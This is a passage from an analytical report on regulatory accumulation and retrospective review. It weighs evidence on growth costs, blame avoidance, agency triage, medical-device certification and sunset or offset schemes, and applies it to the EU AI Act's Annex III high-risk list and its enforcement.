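Y is output, R is the number of pages in the Code, t is time, and u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Present and past page counts can change output's growth rate through the function f and its level through c. The full version also includes tax rates. Dawson and Seater fitted the equation to American data and calculated how output would have grown if the Code had kept its 1949 length.

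Dawson and Seater's 2008 draft estimated that regulation added since 1949 had reduced growth by about one percentage point a year. Their published article, in the *Journal of Economic Growth* (2013), raised the estimate to about two points, a difference that compounds over decades. The draft put 2005 output at 56% of what it would have been under 1949's regulation. Reason's *Regulations Make Americans $4 Trillion Poorer* reports the published figure as 28%, which implies that the economy would have been more than three times as large under the 1949 rules.

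The economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto instead used RegData's word counts for 22 industries in a model of how regulation affects firms' investment in better products and processes. Their estimate was smaller, at 0.8 points a year. In *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, Dawson (2020) suggests that the shorter period and different measure may explain the difference. He also reports a lower figure from his own update of the page-count model.

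| Estimate | Measure of regulation | Period | Reduction in annual output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, draft | Pages | 1949–2005 | About 1 point |
| Dawson and Seater, published | Pages | 1949–2005 | About 2 points |
| Dawson, update | Pages | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto | Restrictive words | 1977–2012 | 0.8 points |

All four estimates use page or word counts to measure regulatory burden. Dawson and Seater defend this by arguing that a meaningless count would not be systematically related to economic outcomes, and that longer rules tend to be more complex. These arguments are reasonable, but page counts and output both rose for most of the period, along with much else, so they could be correlated even if regulation did not affect output. Nobody has observed a modern American economy with the regulations of 1949 for comparison.

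The results also depend heavily on the sample. The 2013 model of productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) had 23 parameters estimated from 57 years of data, which Dawson acknowledges risks fitting noise. When he added eleven years of data, the average effect on productivity halved, and the estimated pattern during the 1970s slowdown reversed. Productivity slowed again in the 2000s, when the Code was growing slowly by historical standards. He suggests that the effects of earlier rules may have built up. This is possible but hard to test, because a slowdown would fit the theory whether rules were growing quickly or slowly.

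Output is also a poor measure of the benefits of regulation. If a factory buys a filter and its neighbours live longer, GDP reflects the cost of the filter but leaves out most of the value of the extra years. The estimates cover only lost production, so a rule could reduce production and still be worth having. Some researchers also doubt that regulation reduces production. Lorber (2013) reports in *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* on a study that found no harm to GDP or jobs from increasing federal regulation.

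Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, have a more convincing design because they study an actual cut. British Columbia adopted a regulatory budget in 2001 and reduced its regulatory requirements by 37% in three years. Compared with other Canadian provinces, its economic growth rate rose by about a quarter of its previous rate. However, the province might have recovered anyway after a decade of poor growth, and the same government also cut income taxes in 2001.

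I would not use any of these figures to judge a single entry on an AI list.

 They are averages over whole rulebooks, and an average cannot show whether the entry on exam monitoring, say, is worth its cost.

### Why removal may be harder than addition

Fear of blame is one likely reason that lists grow more easily than they shrink. Suppose an entry costs 500 firms €20,000 a year each and prevents no harm. That wastes €10 million a year, but firms pass the cost on in software prices and no newspaper reports it. Now suppose an official removes the entry, and a system it used to cover then wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. The family can blame the removal, and the official can't prove that the error would have happened anyway. So even an official who thinks the entry is probably useless may find it safer to keep it. Political scientists call this motive blame avoidance. *Sustaining statehood*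 (2020), a comparison of Denmark and Italy, makes a similar point about elected politicians, who rarely find it attractive to end a policy if they want to be re-elected.

Colorado's experience with funeral directors fits this account. The state stopped licensing them in 1981, and its review office repeatedly advised against starting again. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and in 2024 the legislature voted to bring licensing back. The missing licence was an obvious thing to blame, though it is uncertain whether one would have prevented the scandal, because the state had not been routinely inspecting funeral homes either.

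Firms and workers who already comply with a rule may also want to keep it because it keeps competitors out. Thornton and Timmons cite estimates that licensing raises pay by 10 to 15%. Each licence holder would lose much more from repeal than each customer would gain, so the holders have more reason to lobby. In Indiana, a legislator withdrew a bill to end several licences a week after introducing it, presumably because cosmetologists opposed it. Critics of the bill also warned that beauty schools would leave and that the state would lose more than $1 million in fees.

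Resistance to repeal is stronger because repeal can change pay faster than licensing does. New licensing laws usually exempt people already in the occupation, so the supply of workers falls and pay rises only gradually. Repeal lets newcomers in at once, and pay can fall immediately. Thornton and Timmons take this argument from the economist William White, who called it a ratchet effect. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering* suggests that barriers may also rise over time, because established occupations with political influence can add requirements more easily.

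Finally, reviews take staff time and earn the reviewers little credit. About 36 American states passed laws requiring periodic reviews of agencies and licensing boards, and about half later repealed or suspended those laws, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time.

### Growth as a response to new problems

A more benign explanation is that rules multiply because problems do. Cars created a need for road safety rules, and the internet for rules on cyberattacks. Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach note that people tend to criticise government intervention but demand action on concrete problems such as housing and healthcare. A larger economy may also need more rules. The Cato Institute's *Slow Motion Collapse* concedes that real American GDP and the Code both grew about seven-fold between 1949 and 2005, though it adds that the Code leaves out state and local regulation.

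*Testing theories of policy growth* compared several of these explanations. An increase in public concern about the environment from roughly the lower to the upper quarter of the sample made a new policy about 20% more likely. A similar increase in corporatism, the practice of negotiating policy with organised interests, made one about 80% more likely. Close elections made no difference, and worse pollution had no statistically significant effect.

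That finding counts against the view that growth mostly tracks problems and public demand, but it supports the ratchet less than it first appears to. The study measured public concern indirectly, through party manifestos. Organised interests include environmental groups and unions as well as established firms. Their influence was also much stronger on subsidies, information and other soft measures than on bans and binding standards, and high-risk duties are more like bans and binding standards.

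The two explanations are compatible, because they mostly concern different decisions. New problems and public demand can explain why governments add rules, but not why Maryland kept licensing foresters after three reviews had advised against it. Blame avoidance and the interests of licence holders are more likely explanations for that. Not every area of regulation keeps growing, however. The United States removed many controls on transport, telecommunications and energy from the 1970s onwards, even as its rules on the environment and workplace safety grew.

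### What carries over to AI lists

The licensing record is a reason to expect that routine review will remove few entries from an AI list, even when reviewers recommend removal. It is not evidence that the current entries are unnecessary. The short history of AI lists is also not one of growth alone, since the White House and EU legislators have both already made cuts by political decision.

The EU's division of labour is less encouraging. Knill found that policies accumulate fastest where those who write them are separate from those who carry them out. Here, the Commission proposes changes to Annex III, while national authorities will do most of the enforcement.

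The biggest difference from licensing is what the affected firms want. A licence raises its holder's income, but high-risk status mainly brings costs, so firms currently have good reason to seek a shorter list. European unions blamed the machinery transfer on this kind of lobbying. Firms' interests could change once the Annex III duties begin. A provider that has paid for testing and documentation may want its competitors to bear the same expense. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market, much as a licensing law exempts existing workers, so a provider with an older system could gain from duties that fall only on newcomers. If so, industry pressure to remove entries may weaken just as inspections begin to produce the evidence needed to remove them.

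## Does a longer list draw oversight away from the worst risks?

A longer list can draw oversight away from the worst risks if regulators spread their time across its entries instead of concentrating on the most dangerous ones. This effect can't yet be measured in the European Union, because the high-risk duties begin only in December 2027. The American and South Korean lists are already in operation, but no published study seems to have tested them for it. The evidence comes from other fields, mainly environmental inspection and medical devices. It shows fairly clearly that overloaded regulators neglect some of their duties, but not that they neglect the most important ones.

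### Inspectors, assessors and firms

Removing an entry would free time for only some people, most obviously inspectors at national market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check systems already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement. One authority may be responsible for many entries, so time spent on exam-monitoring software can leave less for welfare algorithms.

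Assessors work for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. Most Annex III providers, including those of exam-monitoring software, assess their own systems, so removing exam monitoring from the list would save assessors no time.

Firms, by contrast, do not share one pool of staff. If the exam-monitoring entry were removed, the company that makes the software would save money, but its testers would not go to work on another company's facial recognition system. Removing an entry would free staff to work on a worse risk only where the same people deal with both. A city council, for example, might use AI to allocate school places, assess benefit claims and screen job applicants, and rely on the same two trained employees to oversee all three. If the hiring entry were removed, those two might watch the benefits system more closely. Large providers with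 several listed products are in a similar position, as are the consultants and lawyers whom many small firms hire.

The argument that long lists waste attention therefore applies best to inspectors. It applies to assessors for only a minority of entries, and to firms only where one team handles several listed systems.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has 120 staff-months to spend on twelve entries. Four of them carry 100 units of harm each and the other eight carry 5 each, which makes 440 units in all. The numbers are invented, and real harms have no common unit, but they make it possible to separate the effect of a list's length from the effect of how the regulator uses its time. If the regulator spends *a* staff-months on an entry, it prevents this share of the entry's harm:

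1 − exp(−0.05*a*)

The first months achieve the most and each further month achieves less. Ten staff-months prevent 39% of an entry's harm, and thirty prevent 78%.

A regulator that divides its time evenly among all twelve entries gives each ten months and prevents about 173 units of harm. If lawmakers delete the eight minor entries, the same approach gives each of the remaining four thirty months and prevents about 311. The regulator can also prevent 311 with the full list by spending all its time on the worst four entries. This is the best it can do, because even the thirtieth month on a dangerous entry prevents more than one unit of harm, while the first month on a minor entry prevents about a quarter of a unit. The full list therefore leads to less harm prevented here only because the regulator divides its time evenly.

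| Entries on the list | How the regulator spends 120 staff-months | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 on every entry | 173 |
| 4 | 30 on every entry | 311 |
| 12 | 30 on each of the worst four, none on the rest | 311 |
| 12 | 26 on each of the worst four, 2 on each of the rest | 295 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a regulator can rarely ignore an entry completely. It has to write guidance and answer complaints. If each minor entry takes up two staff-months, the regulator prevents 295 units instead of 311. A longer list then reduces prevention by itself, but the loss of 16 units is small beside the 138 lost through even spreading.

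Now suppose the regulator was wrong about two of the eight minor entries, and each actually carries 200 units. If it lists all twelve entries and divides its time evenly, it prevents about 327 units. With the short list it still prevents only 311, so removing the eight was a mistake. Dividing time evenly is wasteful if the regulator knows where the harm is, but it offers crude protection if the regulator doesn't know.

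But spreading time evenly would do better than removing the eight entries only if they carried more than about 390 units between them, nearly ten times the regulator's estimate of 40. If only one of the eight had carried 200 units, even spreading would have prevented about 250, and the short list would still have prevented more.

Better information would help more than either choice. A regulator that knew about the two underestimated entries could divide its time among the six serious ones and prevent about 522 units. A regulator that keeps twelve entries but ranks them by the wrong estimates would do no better than one that removes entries, because it would also spend all its time on the original four and prevent 311. The formula leaves out one benefit of keeping the entries, which is that providers would have to test their systems and report serious incidents even if no inspector ever visited.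 Those duties might prevent some of the harm, and the reports might reveal that the estimates were wrong.

### How overloaded agencies choose

Political scientists have studied how agencies divide their time when they have more duties than their staff can handle. They call this policy triage, by analogy with a hospital that cannot treat everyone at once. Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, examined 16 agencies for environmental or social policy in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. Between 2021 and 2023 they conducted 140 interviews, 41 of them with the agencies' own staff and the rest with people, such as local officials, who could check what the staff said. They judged triage by how often an agency sacrificed one task for another and how much it sacrificed. In the worst cases, an agency stopped carrying out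 a policy.

Budget cuts do not fully explain the overload. Zink and colleagues found it in agencies whose duties had grown without a budget cut, and every agency with a budget cut had also received new duties. They also cite earlier research that found new policies improve results only if administrative capacity grows with them.

Agencies' capacity has not usually grown. In the conclusion to their book *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) compare six countries and report that administrative resources for environmental and social policy stagnated at best between 1976 and 2020, while the average stock of environmental policies grew by 662% from a small base. In England, according to *United Kingdom*, a study of the Environment Agency and the Department for Work and Pensions, both agencies now routinely resort to triage, with increasingly severe consequences. Yet Knill and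 colleagues acknowledge that they saw no general breakdown of government in the countries they studied. Some agencies coped well, and triage was more common in environmental policy than in social policy, where voters quickly notice if a benefit fails to arrive.

*Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025) compares how often inspectors visited sites inside and outside the US Acid Rain Program, a scheme to cut emissions from power stations, before and after it began. Inspections of industrial sites outside the programme fell significantly as administrators moved their efforts to the new task. This is the best available evidence that an additional duty can take inspectors away from existing ones. Interviews can show that officials feel overloaded, but they can't easily show what a new duty displaced.

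Oversight did not necessarily get worse. If the power stations did more damage than the sites that inspectors stopped visiting, moving the inspectors was sensible. A count of visits cannot show whether oversight got worse, because it does not measure the harm that each visit prevented.

Whether a long AI list misdirects inspectors therefore depends on how they decide what to neglect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, an earlier chapter of the same book, describe several possible rules. An agency may favour the tasks that contribute most to a policy's goals, which is roughly the assumption behind the third row of the table. It may favour simple tasks because it can finish more of them. It may also deal with older policies first if it is worried about its legal obligations, or favour whatever is new or in the news if it is worried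 about politicians. They do not try to establish which rule prevails.

These rules would produce very different inspections under the AI Act. An authority that preferred simple tasks might check the paperwork for hundreds of recruitment tools and never examine a police system that required months of technical work. An authority that followed the news might spend a year on exam monitoring after one widely reported scandal. Under either rule, a minor entry could take up much of the staff's time, and deleting it would free time for more serious risks. Deleting it would make almost no difference under the rule of greatest impact, because staff would already spend very little time on it.

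The comparison with environmental agencies is also limited because a new environmental policy usually requires the agency itself to act, for example by issuing permits or monitoring a river. A new entry in Annex III places many duties on providers and deployers, but the work it requires of inspectors comes mainly from guidance, complaints and incident reports. It could well add less to inspectors' workload than the average policy in these studies.

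### The queue for medical device certificates

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in 2021, is the best-documented case of pressure on assessors. It required manufacturers of many existing devices to obtain new certificates under stricter rules from assessors called notified bodies. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023, legislators postponed the deadlines for existing devices because they feared that hospitals would lose access to devices.

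The pressure has eased since then, but assessment is still slow. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), the bodies reported 32,898 applications and 18,010 certificates by the end of February 2026. Waiting times are a better measure of delay than the gap between these figures, because one application can lead to several certificates and nearly 10,000 applications concerned changes to existing ones. Among bodies that had issued certificates covering both a specific product and the maker's quality management system, 82% took 13 to 24 months after signing the contract.

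The same survey suggests that a shortage of assessors was only part of the explanation. In about two-thirds of cases, the body and the manufacturer signed a contract within two months of the application, so manufacturers could usually find an assessor fairly quickly. The bodies attributed only 30 refusals to a lack of resources, compared with 131 to incomplete applications and 156 to products outside the body's remit. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes one expert as saying that some bodies had started to run short of work.

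A shorter list of devices would have reduced the number of applications but would not have made the remaining ones complete. Some of the delay came from manufacturers who did not know what the new rules required or could not supply it. Providers of high-risk AI may face the same difficulty because most technical standards are still unfinished.

According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*, a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules. The finding doesn't show whether patients lost useful devices or poor ones, or whether the firms then spent more time on the safety of the products they kept. But it suggests that a firm with limited compliance staff may drop its least profitable products, which aren't necessarily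 its least dangerous.

For AI, the main bottleneck is likely to be in Annex I. From August 2028, an assessor who checks a medical device with an AI component will also have to consider the AI Act's requirements, and few bodies have that expertise. The narrower definition of a safety component should reduce this work, because fewer products will count as high-risk. Deleting entries from Annex III would do little to reduce it unless the entries concerned biometrics.

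Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If it used this power for hiring software, those assessments would begin to compete with assessments of medical devices for people who understand AI.

### The authorities that will enforce the AI Act

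EU member states had not finished appointing their inspectors by mid-2026. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and supervises the bodies that assess AI systems. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. The Commission marked three of these, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

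By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both authorities, twelve had named one or at least published plans, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the AI Act. Germany's law still had to pass both chambers of its parliament. The European Union said the Act had burdened firms more than expected, partly because national authorities and assessment arrangements had been set up slowly.

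Even these counts are uncertain. The Institute lists Denmark as complete, under a law that took effect in August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor. The Danish law may cover only some of the Act's rules. Several countries may also have made appointments since the summer.

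Member states must give their authorities enough staff with knowledge of AI and review the need every year, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 70*. There seems to be no public count of how many national inspectors will work on high-risk systems. Ireland has spread the work across 15 existing bodies and the Netherlands plans to use ten, while Cyprus has given all of it to its Commissioner of Communications. A specialised body, such as a financial regulator, will handle only a few entries, so a new entry on education would not add to its work. In Cyprus, one office must divide its time among all the entries.

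Published staff figures mostly cover work other than overseeing the systems listed in Annex III. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports the size of the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. These teams do not inspect recruitment software, so their size is not evidence that Annex III is too long. The tasks overlap slightly, because Article 75 of the Act gives the AI Office powers over some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a company sold a hiring tool, overseeing it could take some of the Office's time away from the models that may pose the gravest risks.

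Better records could eventually settle the question. The national authorities must report to the Commission every year. If those reports gave the hours spent and the number of serious problems found for each entry, researchers could check whether minor entries were taking time from major ones.

### What share of AI is high-risk?

The amount of work also depends on how many systems the entries cover. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 systems used by companies under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the true high-risk share in its sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58%.

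Both figures predate the exemption for individual systems and the tighter definition of a safety component, which should both lower the share. The Commission's figure was also an assumption, and appliedAI's sample of European AI was not random. There seems to be no comparable count under the amended text. The EU database, in which providers must register most Annex III systems, should provide a better count after December 2027.

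Even an accurate figure for the percentage of AI systems that are high-risk would be a poor measure of inspectors' workload. If companies adopted a million new spam filters and writing assistants, that percentage would fall, but inspectors would have just as many high-risk systems to check. The number of systems under each entry, and how often they go wrong, would be far more useful.

appliedAI could not classify 40% of the AI systems it studied. A firm that doesn't know whether its product is high-risk must pay a lawyer to find out, or comply just in case. That effort does nothing for safety, and it results more from unclear wording than from the list's length. A list of 25 precise entries could cost firms less than a list of ten vague ones. The European Union likewise considered the old definition of a safety component too unclear for providers to apply. Clarifying an entry may therefore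 save more attention than deleting it.

### Ranking, more staff, or tiers

Deleting entries is one way to protect inspectors' time, but not obviously the best. The simplest alternative is to keep the list and rank inspections by risk. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, so an entry doesn't commit the authorities to examining anything in advance. The EU's general market surveillance law, which also covers AI systems, requires authorities to choose their checks based on risk, including likely hazards, a firm's past record and complaints. An authority that does this will spend little time on a harmless entry.

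This is a good answer to the claim that a long list necessarily wastes attention, but it depends on authorities being able to tell which systems are dangerous and acting on what they know. The worked example shows how much a wrong estimate can matter, and the triage studies show that agencies also choose their tasks for other reasons. Self-assessment makes inspections more important too, because for most Annex III systems an inspector will be the only outsider who checks whether the provider did the assessment properly.

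Ranking does not work where the law requires an official decision in every case. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem in 2010, when it began to regulate greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act required permits for sources that emitted more than a fixed number of tons of a pollutant a year. These thresholds suited conventional pollutants, which factories emit in much smaller quantities than carbon dioxide. The agency could not just start with the largest sources, because every source above the threshold needed a permit. *The Tailoring Rule* (Datla 2011) explains that the agency raised the thresholds for greenhouse gases by several orders of magnitude to avoid an impossible caseload. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no power to rewrite the numbers in the statute.

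A market surveillance authority under the AI Act has an easier job because it can legally leave low-risk systems uninspected. A notified body is more like the American agency, since it must examine every product its clients submit. The case for removing entries to save attention is therefore stronger where each listed system needs an outside assessment, and fairly weak for most of Annex III, where providers assess themselves.

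Governments could also hire more inspectors. In the worked example, a regulator that treated all twelve entries equally would need about 294 staff-months, nearly two and a half times its budget, to prevent as much harm as it could by concentrating on the worst four. More staff would help any regulator, but setting good priorities costs less. The record in environmental policy also suggests that governments often don't provide the extra staff. Knill and colleagues describe a partial exception in Denmark, where policymakers must check that the Environmental Protection Agency can realistically enforce a new regulation before they adopt it. The Commission could similarly estimate the inspection time that a proposed entry would need, although national governments would still have to pay for it.

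Limiting the number of entries would be less reliable. Knill and colleagues doubt that governments can restrain themselves by promising to repeal one rule for each new one. They cite evidence that American agencies evaded such a scheme by bundling several provisions into a single rule. A limit of 25 entries would similarly tempt the Commission to combine two narrow entries into one broad one, which might cover more systems without making the list longer.

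Tiers within the list are more promising. Annex III already treats some entries differently, for example by requiring extra checks on remote biometric identification, but nearly all its entries bring the same basic duties. Legislators could create a lighter tier in which a provider had to register its system, supply instructions and report serious incidents, but did not need the full documentation and quality management system. An entry whose risk had fallen could move there instead of leaving the list. Firms would save most of the cost, and the authorities would still receive incident reports, which would help them notice if they had underestimated a risk.

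EU legislators have already used risk to set priorities for medical devices. When they postponed the compliance deadlines in 2023, they generally gave makers of the highest-risk devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. Every device still had to meet the rules, but the notified bodies could assess the highest-risk ones first.

A lighter tier would have drawbacks. Providers would lobby to enter it, and officials would spend some of the time it was meant to save deciding where its boundary lay. It would also need new legislation, because Article 7 allows the Commission to add, modify or remove a use case but not to lighten its duties. Article 43, by contrast, allows the Commission to make the duties heavier by requiring an outside assessment. For an entry that poses a modest risk, the Commission can therefore impose only the full set of duties or none, unless it can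 narrow the entry's wording.

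## What have programmes to review old rules achieved?

Programmes to review old rules have led to many amendments, but there is little evidence that they remove more requirements than they add. Governments have tried four main designs of retrospective review, which means checking a rule after adoption to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. The designs differ most in what happens if nobody completes the review.

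| Design | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency self-review | An agency re-examines rules that it wrote | The rule stays |
| Review clause | A law requires a report on its own effects by a set date | The law stays |
| Sunset clause | A rule or public body expires on a set date unless someone renews it | The rule or body ends |
| Numerical offset | An agency must cut old rules or costs before it adds new ones | The old rule stays, but the agency may not add a new one |

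### Agencies that review their own rules

Since 1980, section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required American federal agencies to review any rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small organisations within ten years of issuing it. Every president since Jimmy Carter has ordered further reviews, and agencies also start their own when a company petitions them or a technology changes.

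The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compared required and voluntary reviews in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007). The nine agencies it studied reported more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by a law or presidential order most often ended with no change. The Agricultural Marketing Service, for example, completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed nothing. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often.

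This doesn't show that voluntary reviews work better. Agencies start them where they already suspect a problem, and often don't record the ones that change nothing. GAO therefore could not calculate what share of all reviews led to a change. Some required reviews also came too late to matter. In nine of its 11 cases, the Marketing Service had already amended the rules several times before the ten years were up. Other required reviews barely examined the rule. One agency concluded that a rule needed no changes because nobody had commented.

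More careful reviews found real faults. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, reviewed a 1988 standard that allowed factories to use a sensor system on mechanical presses. It discovered that no company was using the system, because an approved outside body had to certify it and no organisation had ever applied for approval.

In January 2011 President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13563, which told agencies to plan regular reviews of their significant rules. According to GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), 22 agencies had planned 665 reviews by August 2013 and completed 246. Of the completed reviews, 225 led to an amendment of the Code of Federal Regulations, 18 led to some other action, such as new guidance, and three led to no action.

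The 91% rate of amendment is higher than the earlier results partly because of how agencies chose their projects. Many were probably reforms that an agency already wanted to make, rather than open questions about whether a rule worked. Only three of the nine agencies that GAO questioned in detail said they often checked whether a rule had delivered its intended benefits at the expected cost.

Neither GAO report counts how many changes removed requirements and how many added them. The nearest substitute is what agencies expected their changes to achieve. They cited a lower burden in 99 of the 246 reviews, a more effective rule in 112, clearer wording or other administrative changes in 93, and compliance with a new statute in 44. Many reviews fell into more than one group, and a more effective rule may impose more requirements on firms. Agencies estimated savings in only 38 cases, and GAO did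 not check whether the expected results occurred. The clearest count of removals comes from the Federal Communications Commission, which was not one of the 22 agencies but eliminated about 190 obsolete regulations through its reviews.

Estimates of the overall effect on costs conflict. *Learning from Experience* (Aldy, 2014) reports that agencies identified tens of billions of dollars in savings. The study was written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on government procedure. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, calculated from the agencies' final progress reports a net cost increase of more than $22 billion, along with 17.1 million extra hours of paperwork (*Administration’s Last “Regulatory Review” Adds $22 Billion in Costs*, 2016).

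Both could be right, because agencies listed new requirements as well as cuts in their review reports. The Department of Energy, for instance, included updates it was already making to appliance efficiency standards. The $22 billion also covers only costs, so a stricter standard for refrigerators adds to it even if households save more on electricity than they pay for the better refrigerator.

Aldy questioned how much of the activity was due to the order. He looked at 37 reforms that eight departments and agencies had listed under it. By September 2014, 25 had become final rules, but only 14 of those mentioned the review programme. He also examined 134 major rules, which are mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Eight came from the programme, and none included a plan for its own later evaluation.

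The programme lasted until Obama left office. Brookings' *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration* estimates that it accounted for 3 to 4% of federal rulemaking. In the final round, 14% of its rules were major, compared with 2% of all rules.

One of its rules closely parallels removing an AI entry that better technology has made unnecessary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had required petrol stations to fit pumps that captured fuel vapour. Newer cars had equipment that did the same job, so in 2012 the agency dropped the requirement, which it expected to save $87 million a year. The proposal drew only 30 comments. Blame avoidance evidently does not always keep a redundant rule in place, at least when officials can point to something else that now does the same job.

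### Review clauses in EU law

The European Union relies heavily on review clauses, which oblige the Commission to report on a law by a certain date. One such clause requires the annual review of the AI Act's high-risk list. Since 2012 the Commission has also run the Regulatory Fitness and Performance programme (REFIT), through which it looks for ways to simplify EU law and cut its costs while keeping its benefits.

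The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, assessed this system in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018). The audit covered reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016, according to the summary in *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*. The auditors thought the system compared well with member states' systems. But the Commission, Parliament and Council had no common definitions for review clauses, so it could be unclear whether a clause requiring a "review" meant a short progress report or a full evaluation of costs and results.

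The auditors also could not find clear criteria for deciding which projects belonged to REFIT, and they questioned what it added to the Commission's ordinary reviews. In a broader 2020 survey of EU law-making, the court still listed simpler legislation and better evidence among the areas that needed work.

The 2018 audit assessed whether the Commission planned and managed its reviews properly, not how many obligations they removed. A well-run review can recommend a stricter law. Aldy gives the example of the limits Congress set in 1990 on sulphur dioxide from US power stations, mainly to reduce acid rain. Later research found that the health benefits of the cuts were about 100 times the cost of compliance, which was a reason to tighten the limits. Reviews can correct a list in either direction, so the number of entries they remove is not enough to judge them by.

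Missing the deadline in a review clause usually has no effect on the law. The AI Act's list, for example, stayed in force while its first review was overdue. Section 610 has the same weakness. *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review*, from the think tank American Action Forum, notes that agencies face no consequences for failing to review their rules, and that the reviews they complete are often box-ticking exercises.

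### Rules that expire

Sunset clauses provide the missing consequence, because a rule or agency expires unless it is renewed. Many of the American states that adopted them for agencies and licensing boards later gave them up, but Texas has kept its system since 1977. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each state agency, normally every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright since then. But an expiry date also gives leverage to anyone who can delay the vote, even when nobody wants the rule or agency to end. In 2017, after a dispute over unrelated bills, the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

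Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most federal regulations lapse about ten years after registration. The attorney-general can postpone the date by up to two years, or align the dates of related regulations so that a department can review them together. Departments commonly replace an expiring regulation with a similar one, so the number that lapse overstates how many duties end. To measure how many duties end, a researcher would have to compare each old regulation with its replacement.

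The United States has a narrower version of this for paperwork. Before a federal agency can require the same information from ten or more people, it needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. GAO noted in 2007 that this approval expires after three years, so the agency must apply again to keep collecting the information. The agency therefore has to reconsider regularly whether it needs the information, but it can keep deciding that it does.

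Governments sometimes remove a rule's expiry date. Aldy describes a federal rule that limits ship speeds to protect North Atlantic right whales. In 2013, the National Marine Fisheries Service deleted the sunset clause that would have ended the rule and promised instead to review the rule's costs and benefits within five years.

The most ambitious American attempt, the Department of Health and Human Services' SUNSET rule, never took effect. The department adopted it in January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Most of the department's regulations would have expired after ten years unless it had assessed them and, where necessary, reviewed them. Older regulations would have had a five-year grace period. The threat of expiry was meant to give the department a strong reason to stop missing section 610 reviews.

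The department is responsible for thousands of regulations, including rules on food, medicines and public health insurance. Opponents feared that some would expire because officials ran out of time to review them, and a California county and several nonprofits sued. Under the new administration the department postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, partly because the reviews would have taken so many staff from other work. We therefore can't tell how many regulations would have lapsed. The episode does suggest that automatic expiry is hard to sustain when it applies to a very large body of rules at once. A list of 25 AI use cases would be far easier to review on time, although missing a deadline could still have serious consequences.

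### Removing old rules to add new ones

Offset schemes require an agency to cut existing rules or their costs before it can add new ones. Under the "one-in, one-out" scheme Britain introduced in 2011, a department whose new rule would cost businesses £10 million had to find savings of the same amount in existing rules. Britain later required £2 and then £3 of savings for each £1 of new costs. Canada put a one-for-one rule into law in 2015, and the European Commission has applied its own version since 2022, mainly to administrative costs.

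In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 13771 in January 2017, which required agencies to identify two existing rules to repeal for each new one. President Biden revoked it in 2021. In January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which raised the ratio to ten to one and required the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero.

The official results far exceed these targets. The White House counted 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones for the 2017 fiscal year. For the 2025 fiscal year, it reported well over a hundred deregulatory actions for every regulatory one.

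Independent counts show much smaller effects from the first order. Using data from American Action Forum, the Cato Institute (2020) calculated that regulatory costs had risen by a net $638 million under Trump. That increase is tiny compared with the annual cost of federal regulation, which some estimates put at about a trillion dollars.

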